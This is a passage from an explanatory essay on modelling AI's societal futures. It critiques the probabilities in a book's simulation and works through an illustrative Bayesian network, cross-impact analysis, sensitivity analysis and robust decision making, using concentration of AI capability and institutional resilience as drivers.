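The model next adjusts the answers with 22 causal links. In these links, centralised development makes authoritarian government more likely (with a strength of 0.25) but also improves coordination on safety (0.18), while distributed development makes democracy more likely (0.20). The chapter on these links calls their strengths "empirically grounded" but cites no study for any of them.

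None of the 22 links starts from the question about government, so democratic institutions in this model have no way to help society adapt. They cannot break up a monopoly, support displaced workers or make AI safer. The book's text describes centralisation and authoritarian rule as reinforcing each other, but its list contains only the link from centralisation to authoritarian rule. By including that link, the model assumes that the concentration claim is true.

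The number of simulations does not make up for these problems. The book claims 1.3 billion simulated futures, but its formula for the total (64 scenarios × 26 years × 5,000 random draws × 4 versions of the model) gives only 33 million. Random draws show how uncertainty in the inputs affects the results. With 5,000 draws, the random error in a probability is already below one percentage point. The book's margin for democracy is about 13 points, and more draws would not reduce it.

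### Do the results fit together?

*All 64 Scenarios Detailed*, an appendix to the book, gives the rules for sorting combinations into the three futures. Under these rules, the book's probabilities are inconsistent, because an outcome cannot be more likely than something it requires. Adaptive integration has a probability of 42% but requires democracy, which has a probability of 36.1%. Constrained evolution, at 27%, also requires democracy, so democracy would need to be at least 69% likely. Constrained evolution requires slow AI progress too, which has a probability of 8.9%.

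The causal links that change the six starting probabilities mostly make democracy less likely. Weighted by the probability of their causes, the links' effects add up to 0.48 towards authoritarian government and 0.16 towards democracy. They therefore give little support to the possible defence that the six probabilities are only starting values.

Part of the contradiction comes from misread codes. The last letter of the most likely combination, ABBABB (reported probability 11.59%), means authoritarian government, but the appendix describes the combination as a future in which democratic institutions adapt, and counts it towards adaptive integration. The appendix makes the same mistake with the second most likely combination, AABABB (9.21%). Both meet the rule for fragmented disruption. Moving them to that category reduces adaptive integration from 42% to 21% and raises fragmented disruption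 from 31% to 52%, which reverses the book's main finding.

The causal links also make almost no difference to the top result. If the six questions were independent, the probability of ABBABB would be the product of its six answers:

0.911 × 0.557 × 0.749 × 0.597 × 0.779 × 0.639 = 0.113

This simple calculation gives 11.3%, only 0.3 percentage points below the full simulation's figure.

Other combinations differ from the simple product by far more than the links can explain. BAABAA combines slow progress with general intelligence and unsafe AI. Its product is about 0.03%, but the appendix reports 3.45%, more than 100 times as much. The links should make this combination less likely, because slow progress favours narrow AI and better safety in the model.

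Applying the appendix's rules to the six probabilities, again as if the questions were independent, gives very different results from the published ones.

| Future | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive integration | 42% | 30% |
| Fragmented disruption | 31% | 49% |
| Constrained evolution | 27% | 1% |
| None of the three | 0% | 19% |

The recalculation shows that the published figures do not follow from the model as the book describes it. Nearly a fifth of the probability also falls outside all three futures, although the book claims they cover everything. The recalculated figures are no better as forecasts, because they use the same poor inputs.

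### What experts have been asked

Surveys of experts could supply better inputs, but they tend to ask about the drivers separately. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the source of the automation dates that 80,000 Hours cites. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question asked how much concern various possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% did so for AI worsening economic inequality.

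These answers show that worry about both subjects is common among people who build AI, but not how likely either development is, since a person can be extremely concerned about something with a 5% chance of happening. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of why democracies fail. Inequality is only loosely related to capability concentration, because a market with many AI developers could still make investors much richer than workers.

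The survey did not ask how the risk of authoritarian rule would change if a few companies controlled AI, or if democratic institutions were strong. nonplus's personal estimates come closer to addressing this because they separate company leaders from heads of government.

Asking experts about each driver separately does not show how they think the two are related. Suppose an expert gives a 70% chance that AI becomes highly concentrated and a 40% chance that a country becomes authoritarian. If authoritarian rule occurs only alongside concentration, its chance is 57% with concentration and zero without it. But the same two answers also allow a 14% chance with concentration and a 100% chance without it. The expert might therefore believe that concentration causes authoritarian rule or that it prevents it, and the survey answers would be the same in either case.

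## How could a model weigh the two drivers?

An expert who thinks that concentrated AI causes authoritarian rule can express that view as two probabilities of authoritarian rule, one for a future with concentrated AI and one for a future without it. A Bayesian network combines many such judgements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes such a network as a diagram in which arrows connect variables without forming a loop, and each variable's probabilities depend only on the variables that point to it.

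Networks are useful for events that have never happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explains that an analyst can set out the conditions that would lead to a catastrophe without records of earlier ones. The numbers then have to come largely from judgement. Every number in the network below is invented, so its results show how the two drivers could interact and are not a forecast.

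### Building the network

The network describes one country that is a democracy today.

1. Choose the variables and give each a date. C (concentrated capability) means that by 2035 a few developers control most of the AI computing power the country relies on. R (resilient institutions) means that in 2035 its courts, legislature and elections can still overrule both the government and the developers. The outcome in 2050 is dystopian, fragmented or adaptive.
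2. Draw the arrows. One runs from C to R, because concentration may weaken institutions. C and R each have an arrow to the outcome.
3. Choose the probabilities of the drivers. P(C), the probability of concentration, is 0.7. P(R given C), the probability that institutions are resilient if capability is concentrated, is 0.5. P(R given not C) is 0.65.
4. Multiply to find the probability of each combination. C with R has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and R without C has a probability of 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195.
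5. Choose the chance of each outcome for every combination, and average these chances using the probabilities from step 4.

| Combination | Probability | Dystopian | Fragmented | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C with R | 35% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| C without R | 35% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| R without C | 19.5% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Neither | 10.5% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All combinations | 100% | 24.1% | 26.7% | 49.3% |

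The adaptive total, for example, is (0.35 × 0.70) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.195 × 0.75) + (0.105 × 0.30) = 0.493. The three totals add up to 100.1% because of rounding.

The dates matter because if an analyst measured institutions in 2050, at the same time as the outcome, resilient institutions would rule out dystopia by definition. The network would then appear to prove the resilience claim without any evidence.

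Even this small network needs 11 separate numbers: one for C, two for R and two for each of the four rows of outcomes. Each further yes-or-no driver that affects the outcome doubles the number of rows, so ten drivers would need 1,024 rows. State capacity is an obvious omission, but adding it would mean inventing numbers for four more rows. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts doubted whether more complexity was worthwhile when data are this poor. Their subject was mainly AI-enabled attacks and loss of control over AI, where some inputs are easier to measure than the strength of a democracy.

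### The effect of changing one driver

The chance of an adaptive outcome is 45% with concentration (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%) and 59% without it (0.65 × 75% + 0.35 × 30%). Removing concentration adds 14 percentage points, provided that concentration actually weakens institutions.

A common cause might instead explain the gap between 50% and 65%. Countries with timid courts, for example, might both tolerate monopolies and lose their democracies. Breaking up the AI companies would then leave R at its overall probability of 54.5%, and the chance of an adaptive outcome would rise only from 47% to 55%. In this network, about half of the benefit of removing concentration comes from the assumed effect of concentration on institutions.

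Resilient institutions make a much larger difference. With the probability of concentration still at 70%, the chance of an adaptive outcome is 23% if institutions are certain to fail and 71.5% if they are certain to hold. This calculation leaves the probability of concentration unchanged because a reform that protects the courts in 2035 does not alter how concentrated AI already is. An observer who only learned that institutions were resilient would lower that probability to 64%, since concentration makes institutions in this network less likely to be resilient. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematics for separating the effects of an action from what an observation implies.

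No real policy could make either driver certain, so smaller changes are a fairer comparison. Raising the probability of resilient institutions by ten points, whether or not AI power is concentrated, adds about 4.9 points to the chance of an adaptive outcome. Cutting the probability of concentration by ten points adds 1.4. A government would have to cut it by 34 points to get the same gain, but it might still prefer that if breaking up a company were more feasible than strengthening a court.

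### Dystopia and fragmentation move in opposite directions

Concentration raises the chance of dystopia from 10% to 30%, but lowers the chance of fragmentation from 30.5% to 25%. Combining the two into a single "bad" outcome would show only a rise from 41% to 55%, and would hide the possibility that breaking up AI companies makes fragmentation more likely.

The fall in fragmentation is less secure than the rise in dystopia because it depends on the 30% chance of fragmentation for C without R. If that row were 30% dystopian, 50% fragmented and 20% adaptive, concentration would raise both dangers, dystopia from 10% to 20% and fragmentation from 30.5% to 35%. Concentration raises fragmentation whenever the chance of fragmentation in that row exceeds 41%. Somebody might well choose a figure above 41% if they expect a leading AI project to provoke attacks by its rivals, but would choose a lower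 one if they expect the project to suppress its rivals quickly.

### How much depends on the chosen table?

The next table varies the chance of an adaptive outcome for C without R and keeps the other rows fixed. It shows the gains, in percentage points, from removing concentration entirely or from making resilience certain instead of impossible.

| Adaptive chance for C without R | Overall adaptive chance | Gain from removing C | Gain from securing R |
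|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.0% | 21.8 | 59.0 |
| 20% | 49.3% | 14.3 | 48.5 |
| 40% | 56.3% | 4.3 | 34.5 |

Institutions matter more in every row, and no value between 0% and 100% for the varied cell would change that. This shows only that the ranking depends on other cells, not that it is robust. In the original table, concentration lowers the chance of an adaptive outcome in a country with resilient institutions by just five points, from 75% to 70%. Whoever chose those two figures had already assumed that strong institutions can contain concentrated AI.

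A pessimist about gradual disempowerment would choose differently because, in their view, courts and elections that still worked in 2035 might achieve little against companies that paid most of the taxes and wrote most of the laws. The same person might expect rival AI owners to restrain one another even where institutions were weak. The following table, also invented, shows this view.

| Combination | Dystopian | Fragmented | Adaptive |
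|---|---|---|---|
| C with R | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| C without R | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| R without C | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Neither | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Removing concentration now raises the adaptive chance from 27.5% to about 75%, while securing institutions raises it only from 33.5% to 48.5%. The ranking has reversed, even though the drivers have the same probabilities as before and the overall adaptive chance has fallen only from 49% to 42%. Two forecasters could therefore give similar odds of an adaptive future but disagree about which driver to prioritize.

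Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models for this reason. They think agreement between models about which measure works best may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of any one model's numbers. Here the models disagree. Their largest difference that affects the ranking is in how well a country with concentrated AI and resilient institutions would do, so better evidence about such countries would be more useful than a better estimate of P(C).

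### Where could the inputs come from?

Jackson and colleagues divide evidence for risk models into three types, all with weaknesses. Experimental evidence, such as tests of AI systems, shows what AI can do but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Historical evidence suffers from selective reporting. Expert judgement can cover any topic, but it is slow to collect and open to bias, and experts struggle to give sound estimates without data to start from.

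Researchers can't randomly assign concentrated AI to countries, so experiments offer little direct help with this network. The persuasion experiments, for example, are relevant to institutional resilience, but they measured changes in individuals' opinions, not whether a court survived. Most of the inputs have to rest on history, supplemented by argument.

| Input | Type of evidence | Strength | Main doubt |
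|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C (70%) | Historical: who owns and uses AI chips | Good for today, weak for 2035 | Hardware is becoming more concentrated, but rival models remain close |
| Overall probability of R (54.5%) | Historical: democratic declines and breakdowns since 1900 | Moderate | Past rulers needed many people's cooperation |
| Difference C makes to R (15 points) | Historical: politics of oil states | Weak | The harm appears mainly where institutions were already weak |
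| Outcomes for C with R | Historical: Norway's oil wealth, and disputes with AI companies in 2026 | Weak | Very few cases, and oil companies do not draft laws |
| Outcomes for C without R | Historical: oil-funded and surveillance-using autocracies | Moderate for dystopia, weak for fragmentation | Most of these countries were never strong democracies |
| Outcomes for R without C | Historical: recovery from economic shocks | Moderate | AI could move much faster |
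| Outcomes for neither | Expert: arguments about misuse; historical: failing states | Weak | State capacity and future defences are unknown |

The invented figures for R are far lower than the record of rich, long-established democracies would justify. Using 85% with concentration and 90% without it would raise the overall adaptive chance from 49% to 65%. The argument for a lower figure is that AI removes the need for soldiers, officials and workers, a claim that analysts cannot test against history.

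Parts of a network are easier to check than the whole. An analyst could test the rows for economic shocks on countries that went through the 1970s oil crisis, using only information available before the crisis. Jackson and colleagues call this kind of test partial validation. It could reveal a row that is wrong even on familiar problems, though it would not show that the network is right about AI.

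### Updating the network on new evidence

The probabilities should change as events unfold. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's initial estimate (the prior) and combine it with new data to produce a revised one (the posterior). The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

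posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose the indicator is that, by the end of 2027, a court overturns a government order against an AI company and the government obeys. An analyst gives this a 60% chance if institutions are on course to be resilient in 2035 and a 20% chance if they are not. The first figure is well below 100% because a suitable case might not reach a court in time. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3.

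The prior odds of R are 0.545 ÷ 0.455, or about 1.2. If the event happens, the odds become 3.6, which is a probability of 78%. The chance of an adaptive outcome also rises, from 49% to 61%, and the probability of concentration falls from 70% to 67%.

If the deadline passes without such a ruling, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The probability of R falls to 37% and the adaptive chance to 41%. An analyst who updates only on dramatic events will miss this second kind of evidence, because it is the absence of an event.

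It helps to write down both likelihoods before the event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. A government that was undermining the courts might still obey a ruling about a company it did not care about, but after the ruling it is easy to assume that only a healthy democracy could have produced it.

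### Cross-impact balance analysis

A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, but concentration and institutions probably affect each other. Weak institutions fail to stop mergers, and the merged companies then weaken institutions further. One solution is to repeat each variable at later dates, though each added date requires more invented numbers. Concentration in 2035 would then affect institutions in 2040, which would affect concentration in 2045.

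Cross-impact balance analysis asks experts for directions of influence instead of probabilities. Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001 and explains it in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009). Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if no factor has another state that the combined influences of the other factors favour more.

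The invented judgements below cover three factors. Each number shows the influence on the state named at the top of the column, and the opposite state gets the same number with the opposite sign.

| Influence of | Concentrated AI | Strong institutions | Shared gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated AI | – | −1 | −2 |
| Dispersed AI | – | +1 | +2 |
| Strong institutions | −2 | – | +3 |
| Weak institutions | +2 | – | −3 |
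| Shared gains | 0 | +2 | – |
| Gains kept by a few | 0 | −2 | – |

One scenario combines concentrated AI with strong institutions and shared gains. Institutions score −1 + 2 = +1, so they stay strong, and the gains score −2 + 3 = +1, so they stay shared. But concentration scores −2, because strong institutions break up large companies, so the scenario is inconsistent. Only two of the eight combinations are consistent. In one, AI is dispersed, institutions are strong and people share the gains. In the other, all three factors are reversed.

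Changing a single judgement can add or remove a future. If strong institutions taxed large AI companies but did not break them up, their −2 would become 0, and concentrated AI with strong institutions and shared gains would be consistent. If people reacted to a few owners keeping the gains by demanding stronger institutions, the −2 in the last row might become +2. The bleak scenario would then be inconsistent, because its institutions would score −1 + 2 = +1 and recover. Jedlička finds this kind of resistance missing from gradual scenarios.

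The method is better than a network when experts can say which factors work against each other but would only be guessing at probabilities. It also replaces informal judgement about which combinations make sense. The Centre for Future Generations removed inconsistent futures by discussing pairs and triplets of its nine parameters. A cross-impact table would have shown which judgement ruled out each one. A consistent scenario may still be unlikely, though, and an inconsistent one could last for years before its tensions were resolved.

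*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies cross-impact analysis to the period from 2025 to 2050 and adds shocks. As its title indicates, AI takes the place of human experts. This makes it easy to fill in large tables, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems help estimate the risks of AI. The simulated experts may also share biases from their training data, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

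### Which inputs matter most?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of a result. Many modellers change one input at a time, resetting it before they change the next. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) shows that this method leaves most combinations untested. With ten inputs, it misses more than 99.75% of the space of possible values.

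Changing the original network's inputs one at a time can miss its lowest results. Suppose P(R given C) could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the adaptive chance for C without R anywhere from 5% to 40%. If only one of them changes, the overall adaptive chance never falls below 39%, but if both take their lowest values, it falls to 30%. The outcome for C without R also matters four times as much when P(R given C) is 20% as when it is 80%, because the country is four times as likely to have C without R.

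Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. If every value in the two ranges is equally likely and the inputs are independent, P(R given C) accounts for about 70% of the variance in the adaptive chance, the outcome for C without R for 27%, and their interaction for the remaining 3%. A researcher with time for one project should therefore study whether institutions survive concentration rather than what happens if they don't.

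This analysis complements a network and is most useful before anyone collects expensive evidence. Its results depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the range for P(R given C) were only 45% to 55%, the other input would dominate. Saltelli and colleagues mention the temptation to narrow the ranges until the result looks suitably precise.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

When people cannot agree on probabilities, they can use robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND that starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in southern California tested its plan in 200 simulated futures and found that it failed in 120. Three of the six uncertain factors together explained the failures: less rain, less of it reaching underground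 reserves, and larger effects of climate change on imported water. Keeping the same early steps but adding regular reviews and corrections reduced the failures to about 30.

Scenario discovery is the step that finds such combinations. The usual algorithm, PRIM, searches the simulations for a "box" of conditions that contains mostly failures. Lempert judges a box by its density (the share of cases inside it that are failures), its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and whether it is simple enough to understand.

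If failure in the two-input example means an adaptive chance below 40%, about a tenth of the combinations fail. One box contains all the cases where P(R given C) is below 35% and the adaptive chance for C without R is below 20%. Of the cases in this box, 79% fail (its density), and they make up 88% of all failures (its coverage). A government that dislikes forecasts could still use this result, because it identifies two conditions to watch for and prevent without requiring an estimate of how likely they are.

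Scenario discovery can also reveal a hidden assumption. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money. Two government agencies had concluded that it would, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption and 16 other factors in thousands of simulations, and found that the insurance saved money under almost any other assumption about compensation. Models of AI could easily contain a similar assumption, such as that future governments will never tax AI companies.

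The method needs a model that people can run many times. This network takes almost no computing power, but a detailed simulation of an economy might take hours per run. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trains a fast statistical substitute on a limited number of runs and then searches the substitute's results, which reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. Few people seem to have tried any of this on AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post, reported finding many probabilistic forecasts about AI but no computational work of this kind.

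### Common errors

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. If an analyst applied the likelihood ratio of 3 once for a court ruling and again for a report about the same ruling, the probability of resilient institutions would rise to 92% instead of 78%. An analyst can also double count through the structure of the network. Somebody who expects AI companies to capture regulators might lower P(R given C) for that reason, then lower the adaptive chance for C with R as well. The Centre for Future Generations tried to avoid double counting by choosing its nine parameters from 25 candidates partly for their causal independence. But a model meant to test whether concentration weakens institutions can't treat the two drivers as independent.

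Another error is to present an input as a finding. *AI Futures* lists a 77.9% probability of extreme centralisation among its "discoveries", although that figure was an input to the simulation. The 70% chance of concentrated AI in the network above is also an input. The totals and the effects of changing a driver are results of the calculation. Because they follow entirely from the inputs, they can show what a set of beliefs implies but not whether those beliefs are true.

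Large simulations can also give a false impression of precision, as the ones in *AI Futures* did. In the network above, raising the chance of an adaptive outcome for C without R from 20% to 40% changes the overall figure by seven percentage points, and a million random draws would not show which value is right.

Finally, yes-or-no drivers can hide a relationship in which both extremes are bad. Suppose the adaptive chance is 40% when AI is very concentrated, 70% when a moderate number of developers have it, and 40% when everyone does. A model with only "concentrated" and "not concentrated" has to combine the last two cases. If they are equally likely, their average is 55%, so reducing concentration appears to add 15 points however far it goes. The actual gain in this example is 30 points if the reduction stops at a moderate number of developers, and zero if it continues until everyone has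 AI. Using three levels of concentration would solve this problem, but it would add two rows to the table and six more numbers to justify.
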